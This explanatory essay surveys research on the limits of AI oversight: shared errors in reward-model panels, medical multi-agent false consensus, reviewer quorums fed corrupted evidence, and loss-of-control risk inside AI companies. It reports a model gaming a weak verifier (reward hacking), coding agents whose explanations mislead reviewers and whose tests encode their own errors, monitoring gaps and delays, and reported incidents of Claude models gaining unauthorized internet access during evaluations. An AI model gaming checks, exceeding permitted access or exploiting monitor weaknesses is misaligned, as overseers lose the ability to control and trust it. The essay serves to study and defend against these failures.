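For example, suppose four judges all give a short answer 6 points and a long answer 8. These scores may be right, or the short answer may deserve 8 and the long one 6. In the second case, every judge underrates the short answer by 2 (*h* = +2) and overrates the long one by 2 (*h* = −2). Choosing the long answer is correct in the first case and loses two points of quality in the second, but the scores are the same in both.

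Without further assumptions, no calculation on the judges' scores can measure the shared error or prove that it is small. Scoring more answers doesn't help. Neither does adding a judge, because *h* can be subtracted from the new judge's error too. Even an independent judge helps only if the designer has a reason other than the scores to believe it is independent.

The proof doesn't show that any particular panel has a large shared error. A layer can still use the scores to learn how the judges' separate errors differ from one another. The proof applies only to scores, not to other evidence such as the number of lists.

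Assuming more about the errors can get around this limit, but the results are then only as reliable as the assumptions. The label-free methods for ranking classifiers, for example, assume that errors are independent. Afrin and Shihab also cite CARE, which assumes a particular structure for the hidden quality and the hidden influences that judges share, and can then separate the two.

The other way is to check quality independently of the reward models. If a person establishes the true quality of one answer, *h* must be zero for that answer, which rules out every alternative that gives it a different quality. Each additional answer whose quality is known rules out more alternatives.

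*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a similar limit for training against a single automatic verifier that accepts or rejects answers. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the complete training record has the same distribution whether all accepted answers are right or some are wrong. This would also hold for a panel whose combined verdict follows a fixed rule.

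They demonstrated the problem on a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and earlier ones wrong. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. In another run, they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, and 95.2% of answers were correct. They had built the task to be easy to hack and had first trained the model on some hacked answers, so the effect may differ in size on other tasks.

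### Why picking the best answer finds the shared error

When a system keeps the highest-scoring of K answers, the winner tends to have high true quality, but also a high *c* and a high average *u*. A larger panel makes the average *u* smaller, so *c* becomes the main error that can inflate the winning score.

Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, and quality and both kinds of error follow bell curves. On average, each component contributes to the winner's lead over a typical answer in proportion to its variance. In the panel with only separate error, quality accounts for 80% of the lead. In the panel with mostly shared error, quality accounts for only 49%, shared error for another 49%, and separate error for about 1%.

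Afrin and Shihab also limit how large the winner's error can be on average. If *v* is the error variance of the panel's average, and large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with that variance, the expected error of the winner is at most

√(2*v* log *K*)

To see why, call the *K* errors *z*₁ to *z*_K, and take any positive number λ. The exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of exp(λ*z*ᵢ) over all *K* errors, because the sum includes that term and the others are positive. By the assumption about large errors, each term's expected value is at most exp(λ²*v*/2). Taking logarithms shows that the expected largest error is at most (log *K*)/λ + λ*v*/2. This bound is smallest when λ = √(2 log *K*/*v*), which gives the formula.

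Increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 64 raises the limit from 1.69 to 2.92 for the panel with mostly shared error, and from 0.83 to 1.44 for the panel with only separate error. Both limits rise by only 73%, though there are sixteen times as many candidates. On average, the winner's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the limit.

This slow growth is reassuring only while the assumption about large errors holds. In the bell-curve example, the winner's true quality still improves as *K* grows, although its score becomes more inflated, so the example cannot explain the fall in accuracy in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment. Their training kept changing the kind of answers the model wrote, and probably led it to answers that the evaluators misjudged far more than ordinary ones. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that their guarantee can fail when training moves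 a model toward such answers.

### One noisy check and two independent ones

Measuring the shared error requires an outside check, which may itself be inaccurate. Suppose a human grader's rating is *q* + *η*, where *η* is the grader's error. Subtracting this rating from judge *j*'s score gives *c* + *u*ⱼ − *η*. The same −*η* appears in every judge's measured error, so it looks exactly like an error that the judges share. If *η* has a variance of 1 and is independent of the judges' errors, the panel with only separate error appears to have an error variance of 1.25 instead of 0.25. The grader's error doesn't change how much the judges disagree, so their disagreement can't be used to detect it.

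A second grader with an independent error, *η*₂, solves this problem. The designer measures the error of the panel's average once against each grader and calculates the covariance of the two measurements. Both measurements contain the panel's real error, but each contains a different grader's error, *η* or *η*₂. The graders' errors cancel out on average, leaving the panel's true error variance. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the true variance was 0.625. As the graders' noise increased, the estimate from one grader rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the estimate from two stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

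Both checks must be independent of the judges as well as of each other. Suppose one check is a language model that makes the same error *c* as the panel. Subtracting its rating removes *c* from the measured error, so the covariance contains only the separate errors. The panel with mostly shared error would appear to have an error variance of 0.025 instead of 1.025, even if the other check were perfect. Afrin and Shihab recommend checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate judge. An exact test has no error of its own, so it needs no second check.

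### Tests on real models

Afrin and Shihab also tested five reward models from three families. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each GSM8K problem, and the reward models chose among them. Only about 3% of the answers were right, but 36.7% of the 120 test problems had at least one right answer.

The plain average of all five reward models picked a right answer on 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than a single reward model did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Using five also made the winning scores less inflated. Five other rules for combining the scores, including CARE, taking the lowest score and penalizing disagreement, were right on 7.5% to 10.8% of problems, and none was clearly better or worse than the plain average. These results come from one task and one weak language model, so they are poor evidence about stronger systems.

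In a separate test that measured error against another reward model, four judges from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure depends on which reward model is used as the check, and Afrin and Shihab found that such checks can conflict. Two reward models from different families ranked answers to arithmetic problems broadly similarly (a correlation of 0.42), but on open-ended prompts, which had no exact test, the correlation was −0.21.

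In three pairs of training runs, training on the prompts where the judges disagreed most gave slightly better results than training on random prompts, but the difference could easily have been chance.

Finally, they used two checks on the arithmetic problems, the known answers and a reward model, to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the panel's error. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was no lower than the largest error the scale allowed. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, and shrinking it to a comparable size would take about 100,000 pairs. A designer who only wants to know how often the panel picks a right answer can compare its picks with known answers instead. The 120 test problems put that rate between 5% and 16%.

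## Medical panels that agree on a wrong answer

Reward models return only scores, and scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the models share. Teams of language models that discuss medical cases leave a record of each member's reasons, objections and changes of position. Developers model these teams on the meetings where hospital specialists discuss a patient, hoping that one member will catch another's mistake. A governance layer that reads the discussion may find signs of error that are missing from the final answer.

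### An audit of six team designs

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called MedAgentAudit to examine discussions in six published designs for teams of AI agents. In a typical design, agents with roles such as radiologist or surgeon each analyse the case, and another agent combines their views into one answer, sometimes over several rounds. Each design was tested with four language models on 100 multiple-choice questions from each of six medical datasets, three of them with images, for a total of 14,400 cases. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, so the "specialists" differed only in their instructions.

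Teamwork barely changed accuracy. The published results imply that a single model answered 73.7% of the questions correctly, while the six team designs scored between 70.2% and 74.3%.

To find out what went wrong in the discussions, Zhu and colleagues collected 3,600 logs on separate questions. GPT-5.2 read 720 of them and described each error it found, with evidence from the log. Two clinical experts sorted these descriptions into ten types of failure. Two experts then independently labelled another 360 logs. They found no failure outside the ten types, and their labels agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

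The researchers then used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, as an automated auditor to look for the ten failures at fixed points in the discussions, without influencing the teams. To test the auditor's accuracy, they drew 20 positive and 20 negative verdicts for each type of failure, and three medical experts judged each case without seeing the verdict. The experts' majority agreed with 152 of the 200 positive verdicts and disagreed with 6 of the 200 negative ones. Each failure's rate below covers only cases in which the auditor could check for that failure.

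| Failure | Share of audited cases | Positive verdicts upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads a fact in the case | 16.63% | 13 of 20 |
| Ignores the image or the question | 4.59% | 17 of 20 |
| Team lacks the right specialty | 22.71% | 19 of 20 |
| Agent gives only generic reasoning | 42.73% | 12 of 20 |
| Agent repeats an earlier view | 98.42% | 17 of 20 |
| Agents leave a factual conflict unresolved | 9.33% | 14 of 20 |
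| Team suppresses a correct minority | 5.11% | 14 of 20 |
| Combining agent defers to a role or style | 28.76% | 13 of 20 |
| Combining agent ignores contradictory reasons | 5.48% | 17 of 20 |
| Combining agent reverses itself without new evidence | 18.53% | 16 of 20 |

Some of these rates are probably too high. If the experts would uphold 13 in 20 of all the verdicts on deference, the true rate would be closer to 19% than 29%. Missed failures are hard to rule out. The experts found no missed suppression in 20 negative verdicts, but that result is consistent with up to 14% of negative verdicts being wrong. The auditor saw no suppression in about 95% of cases, so if it was wrong in only 5% of those, the total would nearly double.

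The auditor may also miss the same errors as some of the teams, because Gemini 3 Flash was one of the models under audit. When the agents first read the medical images, the auditor flagged misread facts in 3.6% of analyses by Gemini agents and 8.3% of those by GPT-5.2 agents. Yet the Gemini teams were only slightly more accurate on image questions, at 83% against 80%. Gemini may have read the images better, or the auditor may have misread some of them in the same way as the Gemini agents.

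### Repetition and deference

The 98.42% figure for repetition makes the problem look worse than it is, because a single message that adds nothing is enough to count a case, and the agent may be repeating a correct view. The auditor flagged 87% of the individual messages it checked for repetition. At that rate, if messages were independent, 99.8% of cases with three checked messages would contain at least one repetition.

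Later agreement that repeats an earlier argument is still poor evidence that the first answer was right. In one case, three agents were asked whether ultrasound makes it easier to insert a tube into a neck vein. The study in the prompt had found a benefit in 52 patients and none in the other 188, so the right answer was "maybe". All three agents answered "yes" based on the 52. When the Radiology agent reviewed the combined answer, it repeated the same argument and added general remarks about good practice, so its review should not have made a reader more confident in the answer.

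Zhu and colleagues call the deference in the table authority bias. The auditor counted cases where the combining agent accepted a claim because of the speaker's role, such as "Radiologist", or because the message was long and full of jargon. For images, the auditor also counted cases where the agent accepted a description without any sign of checking the picture. Rates were 41% to 48% on the image datasets and 8% to 25% on the text ones. Similarly, language models in Kim's experiments sometimes copied a single diagnostic tool's errors. But a tool can have skills that the supervising model lacks, whereas a Radiology agent running on the same model as the other agents differs from them only in its prompt.

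Deference appeared in 35.30% of first attempts to combine the answers and in 68.75% of third attempts. (The first figure is higher than the rate for all cases because some designs have no separate step for combining answers.) The rise is weak evidence that deference grows as a discussion goes on. There were 4,802 first attempts but only 96 third attempts, all in cases that the team had not settled earlier. Those cases were probably harder, and the combining agent might have deferred just as often on them in the first round.

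### A correct answer outvoted

A question in a governance layer's queue may look routine because an earlier step has already removed the disagreement. In one of the audited cases, a Radiology agent, a Cardiology agent and an Internal Medicine agent, all running on GLM-4.6V, were asked whether the ventricles in a scan were enlarged. The Radiology agent answered yes and reported a possible mass effect, meaning that something might be pressing on the surrounding tissue. The other two agents described the ventricles as normal.

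The combining agent's output mentioned the disagreement and the relevance of imaging expertise, but it answered no because two of the three agents had answered no. The correct answer was yes. "Mass effect" usually refers to the brain, so the system may have recruited a cardiologist for a brain scan because of the word "ventricles".

A governance layer that received the three original answers would have detected a split vote and could have sent the scan to a person. If it received only the combined answer, that would have been a plain "no". The dissent was still in the log, but nothing in the final answer would have prompted anyone to look there.

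The combining agent would have reached the right answer here by trusting the Radiology agent's title, although the audit counts such trust as a failure. In another case, involving a pelvic CT scan, it did follow the Radiology agent against two others, and the auditor flagged it for deference. An agent that counts votes or trusts titles can reach an answer without looking at the image again.

Preserving dissent would help with only a minority of errors. The four designs with complete data on suppression gave 2,585 wrong answers in total, and the auditor found a suppressed correct minority in 481 of their cases. Even if all 481 ended in a wrong answer, suppression would account for only 19% of those errors.

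In some cases no agent dissented. One question described an infant who was well at birth but developed vomiting, seizures and jaundice after starting baby food. The correct diagnosis was an inability to process fructose. The Pediatrics, Genetics and Neonatology agents all diagnosed galactosemia, an inability to process a sugar that comes from the lactose in milk, on the grounds that baby food had introduced lactose. But an infant with galactosemia should have fallen ill much earlier, from drinking milk.

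### Eight matching answers from one model

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) try to catch errors of this kind with a system called ProbeGuard. They added it to an existing question-answering system that draws eight answers from a language model, each with a written rationale. If the answers differ, the question-answering system retrieves medical documents and draws eight more, for up to eight rounds. It stops as soon as all eight agree.

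The eight answers are random samples from one model, Qwen3-8B, not the views of eight specialists, so they share its gaps in knowledge. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the first eight answers were unanimous on 746 questions (59%) and wrong on 100 of those. On the much harder MedXpertQA, the samples were unanimous on 29% of questions and wrong on 79.0% of those.

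Wang and colleagues' first test for a unanimous answer checks whether the eight rationales support one another. It extends *semantic entropy*, which measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. Two answers fall into the same group if each implies the other. If *p* is the share of samples in a group, semantic entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all groups. Eight samples in groups of four, two and two have a semantic entropy of 1.04. A unanimous vote puts all eight samples in one group, so its semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong.

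ProbeGuard applies the same idea to the reasons. A fixed rule extracts up to three concluding sentences from each rationale, and a separate model estimates the probability that each extract in a pair implies the other. For example, "It is *Staphylococcus*, because the infection began in hospital" implies "It is *Staphylococcus*", but the reverse isn't true. ProbeGuard takes the lower probability for each pair and averages over all 28 pairs. Unlike entropy, this score is higher when the reasons support one another.

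On the unanimous MedQA questions, this score had an AUROC of only 0.587. One likely reason is that concluding sentences often contain little reasoning. In the paper's example, the extracted sentence just restates the chosen option and calls it the most accurate. Comparing eight such sentences mostly tests whether the model worded its answer the same way each time.

### Confronting an answer with counter-evidence

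In the second test, ProbeGuard tells the model that every sample chose a certain answer and asks it to write two to four search queries for evidence against that answer. It retrieves up to eight documents, then asks for eight new answers. The prompt plays devil's advocate but tells the model to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it. An answer has *flipped* if it no longer wins a majority of the new answers.

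In one case, a patient developed pneumonia after spending a week in hospital following a stroke. All eight samples gave the answer as *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital, even though the question included the decisive clue, the week in hospital. The model then searched for information about pneumonia caught in hospital, and after it read the results, all eight new samples gave the right answer, *Staphylococcus aureus*.

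Across three sets of questions, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers flipped, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right answers. The counter-evidence documents caused nearly all of this difference. On MedQA, the devil's-advocate instruction alone flipped none of the 746 answers, and only 1.0% of wrong answers flipped with unrelated documents. Counter-evidence with a neutral instruction flipped 12.0% of wrong answers and 3.6% of right ones, almost as large a gap as in the full test.

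Retrieved documents are an outside check, so they can reveal errors that scores alone can't. But the model that made the mistake also writes the search queries. If it has never learned of an alternative diagnosis, it may not search for it.

The MedQA flip rates were 14.0% for wrong answers and 4.2% for right ones. Applied to the 746 unanimous answers, they give these approximate counts:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
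|---|---|---|
| Flipped | 14 true alarms | 27 false alarms |
| Did not flip | 86 missed errors | 619 correctly accepted |

About a third of the alarms correctly identify a wrong answer, compared with 13.4% of random picks. But if a governance layer sent all 41 flipped answers to a person and accepted the rest, 12.2% of the accepted answers would still be wrong. The test also takes longer than answering the question, with a median of 114 seconds against 72.

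A layer can use the number of answers that change as well as whether there is a flip, since a change in even one or two of the eight answers is a mild warning. The share of answers that stayed the same after the counter-evidence had an AUROC of 0.642 on the unanimous MedQA questions. Combining this share with the score for the rationales raised the AUROC to 0.685.

Wang and colleagues' headline comparison overstates the improvement. On all the MedQA questions, including those on which the samples disagreed, a score built from 34 features of the discussion had an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.512 for agreement at the end of the discussion. But the system keeps going until its samples agree, so final agreement is nearly always complete and could hardly do better than chance. Agreement in the first round already had an AUROC of 0.677.

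The two tests help somewhat on the unanimous questions, where first-round agreement is no help. But the probability that the model assigned to its own text, which requires no documents or further answers, had an AUROC of 0.680, almost the same as the two tests combined. Combining this probability with the two tests raised the AUROC to 0.730.

### When to abstain

A governance layer needs a threshold for accepting answers before it can use a score. ProbeGuard sets its thresholds with *Learn-then-Test*, which is designed to keep the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen limit, α. ProbeGuard groups questions by whether the panel was unanimous at once, became unanimous later, or never did. It always abstains on the last group and sets a separate threshold for each of the other two.

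The designer first needs calibration cases with known answers. For each group, the method tries 20 thresholds, which accept between 5% and 100% of the cases. If a threshold accepts *n* calibration cases and *E* of them are wrong, the method calculates

*p* = the probability of *E* or fewer errors in *n* cases if the true error rate were α

A small *p* means that so few errors would be unlikely if the true rate were α or higher. With 20 thresholds and two groups, there are 40 chances for a bad threshold to pass by luck, so each must have a *p* of at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125. In each group, the method then chooses the passing threshold that accepts the most cases. If none passes, the system abstains on the whole group.

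For example, if α is 15%, a threshold passes when it accepts 42 calibration cases without an error, because 0.85⁴² is 0.0011. With 41 cases it would fail. If one of the accepted cases is wrong, the threshold needs at least 56 accepted cases to pass.

The true error rate among accepted answers is no higher than α in either group, with a probability of at least 95% over the random choice of calibration cases. This guarantee holds even if the score is poor at finding errors, because a poor score only makes the system abstain more often.

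With α at 15%, the rule accepted an average of 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong. At those rates, across all 746 questions, it would accept about 413 answers, about 37 of them wrong. It would refer the other 333 to a person, and about 63 of those would be wrong and 270 right.

The system made many referrals, but it could have met the 15% limit without any, because only 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The method couldn't establish this from the calibration half of the 746 questions, where it would have needed an error rate of about 10% or less to accept every answer. When Wang and colleagues added more calibration questions, for a total of 875, the rule accepted 89.2% of answers at the 15% limit. A 10% limit also became possible for the first time, but the rule then accepted only 21.9% of answers.

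The guarantee assumes that deployment cases are independent draws from the same population as the calibration cases. This matters because error rates differ between specialties. Among 42 unanimous questions on emergency medicine, 26.2% of the answers were wrong, and so were 19.1% of those the rule accepted. The average over all specialties was still below the guaranteed limit of 15%. But a hospital that calibrated the rule on a general mix of cases and then used it mainly in its emergency department could exceed that limit. An attacker who chose which cases to submit would also violate the assumption.

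ProbeGuard has so far been tested only on multiple-choice questions and on three models with eight billion parameters each. Llama-3.1-8B changed 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers on one set of questions, but also up to 28.3% of its right ones. Models differ in how readily they change their answers, so a team that replaced the model would have to calibrate the rule again. Nobody has yet tested the method on a panel of different models, which may share fewer errors than eight samples from one model.

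### The same answer for different reasons

Checking whether models' reasons match is less useful than it could be, because models that are right often give different reasons. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 MedQA questions and had each model list the clinical concepts behind its answer. On average, two models chose the same answer 81.2% of the time, but their lists overlapped by only 8.8%. The overlap is the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number of distinct concepts across the two, so two lists of five with one concept in common would score 11%.

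Bolla and colleagues conclude that models can agree on an answer for different reasons, and that checks across models should also require agreement on the concepts they list as reasons. But when a single model answered the same question again, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14%. Two models therefore differ in their stated reasons about as much as one model differs from itself. A check that required matching concepts would reject many right answers.

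The listed concepts may not have produced the answer, either. When Bolla and colleagues removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again, the answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. It changed for 21.2% when the model's original answer was right and 39.8% when it was wrong. They see this as a sign that models reach right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

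Much of this could be innocent, because a diagnosis that rests on four good clues should stay the same when one is removed. A well-supported answer will therefore change less often than a shaky one. Some of the changes may also be random. OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model, gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs, and removing a concept changed its answer 28% of the time. It is hard to tell how much of that 28% came from the missing concept without repeating the original question as a baseline, as Kim did.

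Reasons that contradict each other are a better warning of a wrong answer than reasons that only differ. One doctor may diagnose pneumonia from a fever and another from an X-ray, and both can be right. In one of the cases that Zhu and colleagues audited, three agents chose the same wrong answer to a question about which lymph nodes count as distant in cancer of the esophagus. One agent's rule classed the nodes near the stomach as regional, while another's classed them as distant. The two rules could not both be right, but the combining agent attributed the conflict to terminology.

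A governance layer could have caught that conflict by comparing the agents' reasons, and then looked up the staging rule. Comparing reasons would not have helped with the sick infant, because all three agents gave the same false explanation. The question included evidence against that explanation in the infant's feeding history.

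## AI reviewers that share evidence, and oversight inside AI companies

The three agents that misdiagnosed the infant had accurate facts and drew the wrong conclusion from them. Reviewers can also reason well and all be wrong, if the facts they receive are false. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database, and a monitoring service reports that no queries are running on it when there are three. Three AI reviewers that consult this service will all have good reason to approve the deletion.

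*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) studies approvals of this kind. In its main test, an action goes ahead if at least two of three reviewers approve it. Here the reviewers are the specialists, and the voting rule (the quorum) is a very simple governance layer.

### Five faults that reach every reviewer

The test covered five kinds of shared cause. The table's third column gives the chance, calculated from He and Yu's formula, that the fault makes a single reviewer approve an unsafe action. The last two columns show how often the quorum approved an unsafe action.

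| Shared cause | Example | One reviewer misled | Quorum fails without the fault | Quorum fails with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A monitoring service gives outdated readings | 94% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Retrieval | A search returns a corrupted document | 89% | 0.7% | 96.7% |
| Tool | A shared tool returns a wrong result | 91% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Derivation | The reviewers build on the same false premise | 86% | 1.3% | 94.0% |
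| Computation | The reviewers run on the same model and stumble on the same prompt | 74% | 0.2% | 82.2% |

He and Yu simulated the three reviewers. They wrote 450 unsafe tasks, such as deleting a database that is still in use, and used the same tasks for every cause, but no language model read them. To introduce a fault, the simulator switched on one cause, exposed all three reviewers to it, and drew each reviewer's vote at random, with a fixed chance of wrongly approving the task.

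The results therefore follow from the probabilities He and Yu chose. If an observation fault misleads each reviewer 94% of the time, it misleads at least two of three in 0.94³ + 3 × 0.94² × 0.06 of cases, or 99.0%. The simulation gave 448 out of 450. The computation fault did less damage only because He and Yu gave it a lower probability of misleading each reviewer, so the 82.2% is not evidence that such faults are less dangerous in practice. He and Yu describe the simulation as a check that their program reproduces the formulas.

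### More reviewers of the same source

He and Yu measure a quorum's protection by its *structural epistemic cut*, the smallest number of faults that together reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If an action needs approval from three of five reviewers, and three of them rely on the same monitoring service, the cut is 1. If each reviewer has a separate source, the cut is 3.

Adding reviewers cannot raise the cut if the number of required approvals stays the same. Any fault that already reached enough reviewers still does, and new reviewers add more ways to collect approvals. Raising the requirement along with the size of the group doesn't help either if everyone reads the same source. When the simulated reviewers all shared a corrupted source, a single reviewer failed in 96.2% of cases, a majority vote of three failed in 99.6%, and majority votes of five and seven failed every time.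 When only two of three reviewers shared the source, the majority vote still failed in 86.7% of cases, because those two were a majority on their own. When two of five shared it, the vote failed in 11.6%.

The larger groups did worse because each reviewer was very likely to be misled. If each reviewer instead had an independent 30% chance of being misled, as in the earlier example of misleading inputs, enlarging the group from three to seven would lower the majority's failure rate from 21.6% to 12.6%. The cut doesn't reflect this improvement because it is 1 in both groups. Extra reviewers of the same source can therefore help if most of them would notice the fault and they don't all miss it on the same cases.

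### What separate evidence requires

Giving the reviewers separate sources made far more difference in the simulation than giving them different models.

| Reviewers | Same source | Separate sources |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97.3% | 6.7% |
| Different models | 96.8% | 6.7% |

The simulator treated all models much alike, so its design explains why using different models brought no benefit. The benefit of separate sources is more credible, because a fault in one source reaches only one reviewer, and an unsafe action passes only if another reviewer makes a mistake of its own. With separate sources, the reviewers also disagreed in 90.8% of cases, up from 25.8%. Separate evidence turns many unanimous errors into split votes, which a governance layer can detect.

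Requiring all three approvals cut the failure rate further, to 0.1% with separate sources, but the rate was still 74.4% when the reviewers used the same model and source. Requiring unanimity also blocks more safe actions. If each reviewer independently rejects 4% of safe actions, a two-of-three rule blocks 0.5% of them and a unanimity rule blocks 11.5%.

He and Yu propose a controller that checks the reviewers' evidence as well as their votes. Before a vote, it selects reviewers whose planned sources differ. If they approve the action, it reconstructs from logs which sources each reviewer actually used, calculates the cut, and allows the action only if the cut reaches a set minimum. Otherwise, the system must replace some reviewers or sources, or change the voting rule, before holding a new vote. The controller treats any unknown connection between reviewers as shared.

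This depends on complete logs and a good list of possible faults. For example, two reviewers may query different services that both draw on one database. The cut for a unanimous pair is then 2 if the list includes only the services, but 1 if it also includes the database.

The list behind He and Yu's figures for separate evidence also leaves out faults in the models. Three copies of one model have a cut of 2 under the two-of-three rule, but adding a fault shared by all three would lower it to 1. A log can record that two reviewers read the same file, but not that their training gave them the same misconception. The controller is therefore a reasonable defence against shared evidence, but not against shared misconceptions. He and Yu treat such hidden links from training as out of scope.

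A higher cut doesn't always mean a lower risk, either. Suppose a quorum fails only when two independent faults both occur, and each occurs in 10% of cases. This quorum has a cut of 2 and fails in 1% of cases. A quorum with a cut of 1 is safer if its only dangerous fault occurs in 0.1% of cases.

He and Yu have also prepared 120 tasks for real models, including the database example, but have not reported results. Each task has three packages of evidence, and in the unsafe tasks one package is corrupted. Each reviewer gets only one package. The design leaves out a simple alternative, a single reviewer that reads all three packages and could notice that they conflict.

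### Eight models and the same corrupted input

*When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026) tested real models on corrupted inputs. Zinner also wrote the earlier work on question difficulty. The study used eight "routes", each a particular model from a particular provider, though some routes may have used related models. The tasks covered arithmetic, constraints, extracting information and calling tools, and each had a pool of corrupted versions. In one condition, all eight routes received the same corrupted version. In the other, each received one drawn at random from the pool.

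To succeed, a route had to flag the corruption, identify what was wrong, supply the correct replacement in a required format and give a final answer. Zinner analysed 1,677 tasks.

| Outcome | Separate draws | Same corruption | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 59.23% | 59.91% | +0.68 (−0.12 to 1.45) |
| At least four of eight fail | 69.65% | 68.99% | −0.66 |
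| All eight fail | 4.59% | 6.98% | +2.39 (0.95 to 3.82) |

Average accuracy hardly changed, but the number of tasks that all eight routes failed rose from 77 to 117. A company that tracked only the average would have missed this increase. The failures overlapped heavily even with separate draws. If the routes had failed independently at the same average rate, all eight would have failed on at most 1.5% of tasks. Some tasks were probably hard for every model, and separate draws sometimes picked the same corruption.

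The study did not meet its own criteria for confirmation. The analysis weighted every task equally, although the protocol called for fixed equal weights for groups of tasks. The study also skipped a check that it had to pass before data collection, and it failed when Zinner applied the check afterwards. The comparisons in the table were made after the main analysis, which measured how strongly failures clustered on the same tasks. Clustering of failed repairs was 12.9% higher with the same corruption, but the results for unnoticed corruptions and wrong final answers were compatible with no change. The increase in joint failure is therefore plausible but tentative. It also concerns failed repairs, and a route could fail to repair the input in the required format but still give the right final answer.

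Separate inputs helped much less here than in He and Yu's simulation. One reason is that separate sources are most useful when most of them are right. All of Zinner's routes received corrupted inputs, while the other two reviewers in the simulation had truthful evidence.

### Agents whose work shapes their own checks

AI companies increasingly use models to write their software, review it and watch the models that write it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how oversight of this work could fail. The researchers, from Oxford, SaferAI and elsewhere, apply hazard analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to a description of a typical AI company that they assembled from public documents. They use one method to find ways that oversight can weaken through ordinary use, without any single part failing.

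A coding agent usually submits its changes with an explanation of what they do and why. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this anchors the human reviewer, who checks that the code fits the explanation instead of independently working out what the code does. For example, if an agent writes that it has removed a duplicate permission check, a reviewer who accepts this may confirm that the deletion is tidy without asking whether the remaining check covers the same cases. If an AI reviewer also relies on the explanation, one false statement can mislead both reviewers, so their approvals have a cut of 1.

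The paper asserts that even a careful reviewer is anchored, but it doesn't measure the effect. In Kim's bearing experiment, specific measurements made models harder to mislead, which suggests that an AI reviewer with detailed test results would be less likely to accept a false explanation than a reviewer with only the code.

But the tests may not be independent of the agent they check. After a company accepts an agent's code, tests and documentation, the agent reads them as background for its next task. Over months, the company's files reflect more and more of the agent's judgments, including its mistakes. For example, an agent that wrongly treats missing values as zero may write a test that expects zero. The agent's faulty code will then pass the test, and a correct program will fail it.

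Several safeguards can also weaken at once, because the same policies control them. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers as the amount of code grows. Each decision may be sensible on its own. If three safeguards each independently catch 90% of errors, 0.1% of errors get past all three. If each catches only 80%, 0.8% get past. Replacing the agent's model has a similar but immediate effect if the monitors keep settings chosen for the old model.

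Monitoring may also come too late. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week. A reviewer can accept code before a warning arrives, so coverage alone is a poor measure of whether monitoring can prevent harm.

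Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of these problems occur inside a real company. Language models suggested some of the candidate problems, which the researchers acknowledge could skew the list. They recommend that companies regularly give auditors data on review quality, workload per reviewer, time from alert to intervention, and the number and age of permission exceptions. Auditors could use these records to detect a gradual decline that a written safety policy would not reveal.

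### Transcripts that a search missed

A company's own monitoring can fail because reviewers never receive the relevant record. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

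According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts from evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To work quickly, it had relied on AI agents to search for these transcripts, and they missed a set with internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling files to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it contained a fourth incident. Asking more models to review the original 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed that incident.

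Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is good evidence that such incidents were rare, but weaker evidence that there were no others. A process that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time. All four came from evaluations built by one partner, so finding them is little evidence of how well the process would detect a different kind of incident. Because Claude reviewed the conduct of other Claude models, the reviewer may also share some of their blind spots.

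### An outside evaluator with the company's report

METR also assessed Anthropic's monitoring more directly in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

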